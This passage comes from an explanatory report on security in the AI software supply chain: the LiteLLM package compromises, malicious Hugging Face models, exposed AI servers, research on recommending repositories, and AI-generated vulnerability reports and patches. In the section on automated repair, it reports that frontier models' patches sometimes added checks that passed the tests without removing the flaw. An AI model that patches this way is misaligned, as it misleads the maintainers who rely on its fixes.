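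The next day, FutureSearch published what was in effect a map of the projects downstream of LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* covers 2,337 packages on PyPI that declare LiteLLM as a dependency and sorts them by the versions they allowed at the time:

| Version of LiteLLM that the package asks for | Packages | Could install a bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version, with no maximum | 1,388 | Yes |
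| A range that includes the bad versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ends before the bad versions | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

Of the 2,337 packages with a recorded direct link to LiteLLM, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted a bad version. The developers of the other 283 had set version limits that kept the malware out. A useful map must therefore include the permitted versions, or it will produce false warnings for about one package in eight. FutureSearch left out packages that depend on one of these 2,337 without listing LiteLLM themselves, so the true number at risk was higher.

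PyPI puts the share of LiteLLM installations that fetched a bad version during the attack at about 40% to 50%, below the 88% figure. Many developers use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in their software and keeps the old version in place even when the project's requirements would allow a newer one.

Sources disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI runs the site and received the reports. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, which is compatible with FutureSearch's count of 46,996 in the first 46 minutes.

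PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. If FutureSearch's map had existed beforehand, nobody could have used it to warn people before that first report, but it could have reduced the harm afterwards. A stolen key works until its owner replaces it, and developers who didn't know their software contained LiteLLM would have had no reason to replace their keys.

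A simpler precaution, which needs no map, would have kept the malware off many computers. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions less than, for example, three days old. PyPI had blocked the bad versions long before three days had passed. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. If everyone waited, fewer people would discover an obvious problem like the crash, though security researchers would still scan new uploads.

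One confirmed victim was Mercor, a $10 billion company that provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK based the estimate on signs of exposure and said the figures needed independent checking. An organisation on its list may have downloaded the malware without losing anything.

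### The second attack on LiteLLM

On 21 October 2026 an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM, this time after getting in with an administrator's key to an internal tool. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the key to a file that the company had accidentally put in a public repository in May. Somebody deleted the file about three hours later, but it remained in the repository's history, and nobody cancelled the key.

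In October the attacker used the key to enter the tool, where they found a login token that gave full control of BerriAI, LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. They then changed the release system to build LiteLLM from their own altered fork, which belonged to an organisation called Berri-AI, the real name with a hyphen added.

A map of forks might have included this copy, but it would have looked like any other. The danger came from a new connection between the release system and the fork, which the attacker created in a private repository. A scan for keys in public code, a type of check Lazarine's pipeline includes, could have found the original mistake in May. But LiteLLM's team had already noticed the key within hours and still needed to cancel it.

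The attack also got around PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a protection that LiteLLM had adopted after March. It lets a project restrict uploads to its own release process, so a stolen PyPI key is no longer enough. FutureSearch argued that this would have prevented the March attack, but it didn't stop the October one because the attacker controlled the release process itself.

PyPI froze the bad version less than two hours after its release. The cloud security company Wiz estimated that users had downloaded it about 49,000 times by then, Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use.

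A map compiled the next day, as the one in March was, would have been too late to protect those accounts. An up-to-date list of LiteLLM's dependents could have let PyPI or the maintainers alert many developers the same morning. The list would have missed companies that use LiteLLM only in private code, because they do not appear in any public record.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Attackers can also hide code in some model files, and loading the file can run it. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. The latest large count is far higher, but it covers "unsafe/suspicious issues" rather than malicious models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported that the company had found 352,000 such issues in 51,700 models by 1 April 2025. It had scanned 1.41 million repositories, so at most 3.7% of them contained flagged models.

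In May 2026 The Next Web (2026) used these figures to support its claim that the problem of malicious models "has scaled". Attacks may well have become more common since 2024, but comparing 100 malicious models with 51,700 risky ones does not show whether they have, or by how much. Protect AI counts any model that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its developer intended, so its list can include ordinary models in an old format. The number of flagged models also depends on how many models the company scans.

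To find malicious models, JFrog's scanners first flag those that execute code during loading, and a second system then checks whether the code is harmful, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. JFrog also says the other scanners on Hugging Face raise many false alarms, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells a competing product.

A map can't give warning of a newly uploaded malicious model, because no project links to it yet. Once someone identifies the model, recorded links can help find its users. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, searched GitHub code for flagged models.

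Fine-tuning a malicious model can run a command hidden in its file without copying that command into the new model's file. The new model could therefore be safe to download even though its developer's passwords have been stolen. A list of the models trained from a malicious one is useful for identifying their developers, who are the first people to warn, even if scans of their models find nothing.

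Many other people may have downloaded the malicious model, tried it once and published nothing. They would not be on the map at all.

### Servers open to the internet

An AI server can be unsafe even if its code has no flaw. If an operator connects it to the internet without a password, strangers can use the model at the operator's expense and may be able to read private data. Researchers find such servers by searching the internet for machines that respond like a known AI program.

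In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, addresses where an AI service answers requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check at the level of the web connection (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Some of the other 98% may still be protected, because a program behind the address can require its own password or key.

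Wiz scanned about 3,000 public LiteLLM servers and found that 9.6% either accepted the default administrator key or needed no login, as Shriki (2026) reported in *Off Guard*. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 servers that run models with Ollama, and 31% responded without requiring a login. Intruder compares this with 18% in a Cisco study from September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. But Intruder contacted only servers that listed a model, and Cisco may have chosen its servers differently, so the two figures may not show a trend.

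A map of repositories would not help find these servers because it doesn't cover the settings on each machine. Two companies running the same version of LiteLLM with the same dependencies would look identical on the map, even if one had set a new administrator key and the other had kept the default.

Flaws in the code can make an insecure setting more dangerous. Wiz's researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to examine LiteLLM and found two flaws. One lets an attacker bypass the login in one of its features, and the other lets a logged-in user take full control of the machine. An attacker who can log in with the default key may not need the first flaw to exploit the second. An operator who installs a repaired version should also change the key, because strangers could otherwise still use the service.

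### What is missing from case reports

These cases show what can happen to AI software, but not how often it happens. All of them became public, and most involve well-known software that security companies have good reason to study, so they aren't a random sample. Three of the six rows in the table concern planted code, but that doesn't mean planted code causes half of all incidents.

Records of real attacks leave out those that nobody has discovered. The March attack on LiteLLM lasted only a few hours, partly because a mistake in its malware crashed a computer. As the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out, the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer without that mistake (InfoQ, 2026). Other attackers may have written similar malware without the mistake.

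Victims are hard to count even after an attack is discovered. Five days after the October attack, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, according to Martin. Some may have replaced their keys in time, while others may have missed a theft or kept quiet about it. Download counts do not show how many organisations were affected, because one automated build system can download the same package many times in a day.

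Researchers could measure at least one kind of attack directly. After the March incident, LiteLLM's team compared the published releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching source code on GitHub and found no differences. Repeating this comparison on a random sample of AI packages would estimate how often published packages contain code missing from their source. Someone would have to examine each difference, since many would have innocent explanations. The method could detect attacks like the two on LiteLLM, but it would miss malware an attacker had also added to the project's own repository.

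## Replacing and repairing vulnerable AI code

A developer who learns that a repository contains a flaw can switch to another repository or repair the code. Lazarine's group has worked on both approaches. In 2024, it presented a method that suggests alternatives to insecure repositories. The suggested alternatives in its examples had far fewer scanner findings than the repository they were meant to replace, but the researchers did not test whether they were safer to use.

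Repair is slow even after someone reports a flaw. By November 2026, the AI company Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, most of them found with its own models, and the projects had released fixes for 629, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

### How the method finds alternatives

For the 2024 paper, Lazarine and colleagues collected 990 repositories by searching GitHub for "Hugging Face". They linked two repositories if the same user had been active in both, and drew a separate graph for each of four activities: forking a repository, watching it for updates, reporting an issue and proposing a code change.

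An algorithm also converted each repository's name, description and introductory "readme" file into a set of numerical features, so repositories with similar descriptions got similar numbers. In some tests, the team also included the number of scanner findings of each type as features.

A neural network combined the links and features into an embedding for each repository. To find alternatives, the method ranks the other repositories by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

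```
similarity(a, b) = (a . b) / (length of a * length of b)
```

The dot is the dot product, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two that have nothing in common have a similarity of 0.

Suppose that the student who wrote Leafsort wants to replace the invented toolkit Lumen. She has two candidates, Petal and Bramble, and each toolkit has a number for image terms, one for language terms and one for scanner findings:

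| Toolkit | Images | Language | Findings | Similarity to Lumen without findings | Similarity to Lumen with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen | 3 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Petal | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Bramble | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Petal is a better replacement for Lumen than Bramble because it does the same job as Lumen and has no findings. But if the similarity search counts the number of findings as a feature, Bramble ranks first because it has as many as Lumen. The search can therefore favour repositories with similar problems. Comparing only what the repositories do, and then sorting the shortlist by number of findings, would make more sense.

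The effect is less direct in a real embedding, where the network mixes the features with the links. Lazarine and colleagues tested embeddings with and without the findings, but their description of the case study doesn't specify which kind they used.

### Similar or safer

The team compared 11 ways of making embeddings by using each to rebuild the original graphs. A good score means that repositories that share users got similar embeddings. The best method overall, a graph convolutional autoencoder, had a mean average precision of 0.34 to 0.49 out of 1, depending on the graph. A graph attention autoencoder, the same general type of network as the later SSAIF-GATE, came second on two of the four graphs.

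Adding the scanner findings lowered the best method's score by 12% to 20% in three of the graphs. Lazarine and colleagues conclude that these methods struggle to represent both what a repository does and how vulnerable it is at once. Another possible explanation is that the scanner findings have little to do with which repositories share users and only add noise to the network's input.

Rebuilding a graph is a poor test of suggested replacements, because someone might watch both a speech recogniser and an image generator out of interest, though neither could replace the other. A more direct test would be to give developers a task and a few suggested repositories, and record how many of the repositories they could use.

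The case study gets closer to this. The team looked for alternatives to HugNLP, a library for processing language, and picked out three repositories with similar embeddings:

| Repository | Purpose | Scanner findings |
|---|---|---|
| HugNLP | General library for language processing | 248 |
| KNN-Transformers | Training models that turn one text into another | 9 |
| T5-flax-gcp | Tutorial on training such a model | 2 |
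| T2t-tuner | Training such models with the Transformers library | 1 |

The difference is less impressive than it looks. The scanners had findings in only 537 of the 990 repositories, so one picked at random would have had a 46% chance of having none, which is better than any of the three suggestions. The method's contribution is finding repositories that, like HugNLP, deal with language, but the case study doesn't measure how well they would do HugNLP's job.

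Size probably explains part of the difference too, since a tutorial normally has much less code than a general library. T2t-tuner also relies on Transformers for much of its functionality, and a scan of T2t-tuner's own files doesn't cover flaws in that library. A fair comparison would account for both code size and flaws in Transformers.

T2t-tuner had only three forks and 18 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Lazarine and colleagues consider finding such an obscure project a strength of their method, since a developer might never have found it with an ordinary search. But a project with few users may have nobody looking for its flaws or releasing fixes.

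The 2024 method recommends a repository because its embedding is similar to the insecure one's, but the group's 2026 algorithm, SSAIF-GATE, treats similar embeddings as a sign of a hidden link through which the two repositories may share flaws. If Petal's developers had copied Lumen's loading function, the student could switch from Lumen to Petal and still have the vulnerability. Anyone who uses embeddings to find a replacement should check whether it contains the same flawed code.

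Lazarine and colleagues acknowledge that some developers can't switch. T5-flax-gcp, for instance, uses the AI library JAX, so a team whose software runs on PyTorch would have to rewrite part of that software. The researchers propose a tool to help these developers decide whether a flaw matters for their purposes and how to fix it.

### Automated repair

Lazarine's paper on repairing AI code with a language model was still under review in January 2026. A 2025 workshop paper dealt with training models to write safer AI code. Such training could prevent some flaws but wouldn't remove those in code already in use.

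An automated repair can look right and still fail. Suppose that a language model has to fix `read_weights`, Leafsort's function for loading pickle files, and produces this:

```python
def read_weights(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        data = f.read()
    if b"system" in data:
        raise ValueError("unsafe file")
    return pickle.loads(data)
```

The patch makes Leafsort reject pickle files that contain the word "system". This blocks files that directly call `os.system`, a Python function attackers often use to run commands, but an attacker can instead use `subprocess.Popen`, which also runs commands and doesn't contain the word. The student would miss the remaining flaw if they tested the patch only with a file that calls `os.system` directly. The patch would also reject a harmless model if one of its labels were "ecosystem".

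A proper repair would use a format that can't contain instructions, such as safetensors:

```python
from safetensors.torch import load_file

def read_weights(path):
    return load_file(path)
```

This version returns only arrays of numbers. The student would have to convert her old model files and add code that builds the model from the numbers, so a tool that changes only this function could not complete the repair.

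Researchers at the password manager company 1Password found the same kinds of mistakes in a 2026 test of the AI models ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe asking the models to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. In some runs a model had a single attempt, in others it could try again after feedback from a checking tool, and in others it could explore freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete their instructions were.

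Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add flaws or hide them than to fix a known flaw.

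That conclusion is probably too broad. The six flaws were unusually difficult, and stronger models have come out since the test. Unsafe loading of pickle files is a much simpler problem with a well-known solution. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security fixes, contributed 72 of them to open-source projects between April and October 2025. This shows that AI can produce useful repairs, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

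### Use outside the laboratory

The clearest practical use of the group's work is in the AI Risk Database. Robust Intelligence created this free tool in March 2023, according to MITRE (2023), which joined the project that year. Indiana University helped improve the automated checks. Its researchers were adding a way to scan the GitHub repositories behind the models, so that users could see publicly reported flaws in the code used to create a model (Robust Intelligence, 2023). That summer, undergraduates began collecting models from Hugging Face and checking their source code, with a gift from Robust Intelligence, according to the Kelley School of Business.

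This modest form of mapping connects a model with the code behind it, so a person who looks up the model can see a warning before downloading it. The scan depends on knowing which repository belongs to the model, and Lazarine's later pipeline may have found a GitHub address for only about one model in nine.

It is unclear whether MITRE still maintains the database. MITRE's *Privacy Policy* for the site covers vulnerability reports from people who sign in with an account such as GitHub. The policy shows how outsiders could contribute, but not whether anyone still adds models or checks the reports. An outdated database could mislead users, because a model with no warnings may not have been scanned recently.

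Indiana University's new project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, could test the research better. Samtani's team will work with Jetstream2, a foundation-funded cloud computing service for researchers, to test the team's tools for choosing safer models and generating patches, Darth Sahara reported. The service supports hundreds of federal research projects. Security experts from OmniSOC, a joint cybersecurity centre for universities, will also take part.

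A shared service like this could show whether scientists act on a warning, without the team having to guess from embeddings. The team could count how many switch to a suggested model, how many install a patch and how many return to the original because the replacement doesn't work for them.

### How many reported flaws get fixed

Anthropic maintains the largest public record of flaws found by AI. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which companies and open-source organisations use its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers and lists many of them in a public ledger. The software includes far more than AI projects, but its maintainers face the same task as Lumen's.

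By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and put 7,349 of them in the ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sorted the entries, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the result:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
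| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, about 4% of the roughly 5,000 reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compares those fixes with all 37,966 findings and writes that this looks like "a staggering failure", but most of the findings had not been reported to maintainers, who therefore couldn't fix them.

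Even 4% is too low. KIberblick, a German site about AI, compared Garrity's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings as patched. That count includes flaws that projects fixed without replying to Anthropic, and it raises the share to 12%. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same article.

Many of the reports may also have been too recent to judge fairly. Anthropic added 4,613 of the 7,349 public entries after 8 September, less than two months before the count, and its policy normally gave maintainers 90 days. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days of a report would be a better measure, but neither total shows it.

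KIberblick runs a much smaller search. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick credits checking each finding and sending evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. That is plausible, but it is describing its own service, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix or its reports older. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference by itself, since KIberblick sent an average of eight to each project and Anthropic sent seven or eight to each of 680 projects.

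Reviewing candidate flaws causes delays, as does fixing them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026), Anthropic reported that people had so far reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws. Most were therefore still awaiting review, and no maintainer had seen them.

### Who checks the reports

Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. Projects have to apply, and their maintainers provide instructions for building the software so that an AI agent can test it offline. Maintainers had submitted 116 requests on the service's GitHub page by the day after the launch, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026). Because the reports may contain false alarms,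 Anthropic sets no deadline after which it will publish them.

Maintainers can also supply a threat model, which specifies what code the scanner should test and what counts as a vulnerability. The student behind Leafsort could write that she loads only models she trained herself, and the scanner could then leave out the warning about `pickle.load`. This would solve a problem that the fixed severity labels in Lazarine's pipeline can't, but the student would need to update the threat model if she turned Leafsort into a public website.

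The service makes scans faster by leaving the checking to maintainers, which can be a lot of work. For example, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received 45 reports from Anthropic, Poireault wrote. Of the 34 covered in Stenberg's published results, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck.

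Garrity sees this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are correct. But that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security companies had reviewed, and KIberblick notes that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as correct. VulnCheck attributes curl's reports to OSS Scanner, which skips the review. The two rates therefore describe different groups of findings, and curl is only one project, whose code people have examined closely for years. For a maintainer who uses the scanner, curl's experience is probably still more relevant than Anthropic's figure.

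OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, has had a similar experience with reports from many sources. Its executive director wrote that it used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70. Caswell (2026) says in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that slightly more than 400 reports arrived in a year and 43 led to a published CVE. The other 90% also took up experts' time, and showing that nobody can exploit a suspected flaw is often harder than confirming a real one.

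Some of the workload comes from duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes several attempts to help. The US government announced a clearing house for vulnerability reports in July, and companies and foundations launched at least five repair projects within about two months. A shared list of known reports would help with duplicates, but somebody would still have to write and test each repair.

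Meanwhile, maintainers will have less time to fix flaws before they are published. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45 days, instead of 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a flaw one AI model can find will probably not stay secret for three months, because another model can find it too. The company acknowledges that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers and promises to send a patch with the report where possible.

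Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. That share could rise as attackers have more time, and some attacks go unnoticed. Still, the low share suggests that maintainers with 50 reports and time for ten repairs can remove most of the danger if they choose the right ten.

### Ranking repairs by reach

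A map could help with this choice by showing how many other projects each repair would protect. Caswell urges companies to find out which open-source projects they depend on, so that they can quickly identify affected products when a serious flaw appears. Someone with the same information about many projects could direct volunteers, money or AI tools to the repairs that matter most.

A simple count of linked projects would be a bad guide, though, because a repair doesn't reach all of them. Suppose that three invented toolkits each have one unrepaired flaw. Lumen has 300 forks. Trellis and Canopy have 200 and 90 dependents, which are projects that declare them as a dependency. To estimate what each repair achieves, multiply the number of linked projects by the share in which an attacker could use the flaw, and then by the share that would take up the repair without being asked:

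| Toolkit | Linked projects | Flaw is usable | Take up the repair | Projects protected | Days of work | Protected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen | 300 forks | 40% | 5% | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Trellis | 200 dependents | 50% | 70% | 70 | 5 | 14 |
| Canopy | 90 dependents | 80% | 75% | 54 | 2 | 27 |

Ranking by number of links puts Lumen first and Canopy last, but ranking by projects protected per day of work reverses the order. The percentages are invented, though Lumen's 40% is close to the share that Lefeuvre and colleagues found for forks. Researchers could estimate what share of dependents and forks adopt a repair by counting how many had the new code 90 days after past fixes.

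The table also weights all projects equally, so an abandoned student project counts as much as a product with a million users. This is a serious weakness because a small share of models on Hugging Face accounts for nearly all downloads. Weighting each project by its downloads would help, though download figures don't show whether the software is exposed to attackers.

Repairs can be slow to reach dependent software even when its owners want them. Zorz explains that when software is built from many components, each component needs its own patch and new release, one after another. Suppose an app depends on Fernfinder, which depends on Lumen. Lumen releases a repair on day 0, Fernfinder adopts it on day 20 and the app adopts it on day 40. Anthropic used to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details of a flaw, but under its new policy it will wait only 30. The app's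 users would be exposed for ten days after attackers could read how the flaw works. A map of recorded dependencies would let Lumen's maintainers warn both projects on day 0.

### Sending repairs to copies

The strongest objection to ranking by reach is that forks don't automatically receive a repair made at the source. In the example, attackers could use the flaw in 120 of Lumen's 300 forks, but only six owners would add the repair on their own. The map would be most useful here after the repair, when someone could use it to send the repair to the other owners.

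Suppose a volunteer spends one day preparing a patch and sending it to the forks' owners, and this raises the share who adopt it from 5% to 30%. The number of protected forks rises from six to 36. Gaining 30 protected forks for one day of work is better than any of the three original repairs.

But that calculation ignores the people who receive the messages. If each owner needs 20 minutes to read one and decide what to do, the result depends on how carefully the volunteer chooses the recipients:

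| Who gets a message | Messages | Owners' time | Time spent where the flaw is not usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fork | 300 | 100 hours | 60 hours |
| Only forks with a usable flaw | 120 | 40 hours | None |

Even with the shorter list, the owners need a total of five working days. Including the volunteer's day, the campaign protects five forks per day of work, a worse rate than repairing Trellis or Canopy. If the message includes a tested patch that an owner can check in five minutes, the owners need only ten hours in total, and the campaign protects about 13 forks per day. Sending more alerts can therefore make things worse, but choosing the recipients well and including a good patch can make the alerts worthwhile.

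A clone detector could filter out most forks that no longer contain the flawed function. It wouldn't show whether an attacker can reach the function in the remaining forks, so a real list would fall between the two lists in the table.

Predicted links would add projects like Leafsort. They would hardly change the ranking of repairs, because fixes don't reach pasted copies automatically, but they could help when someone sends out patches. The volunteer would first have to check each candidate for the copied function. If the volunteer found it in Leafsort, the student could get a message that names `read_weights`, explains where it came from and includes replacement code.
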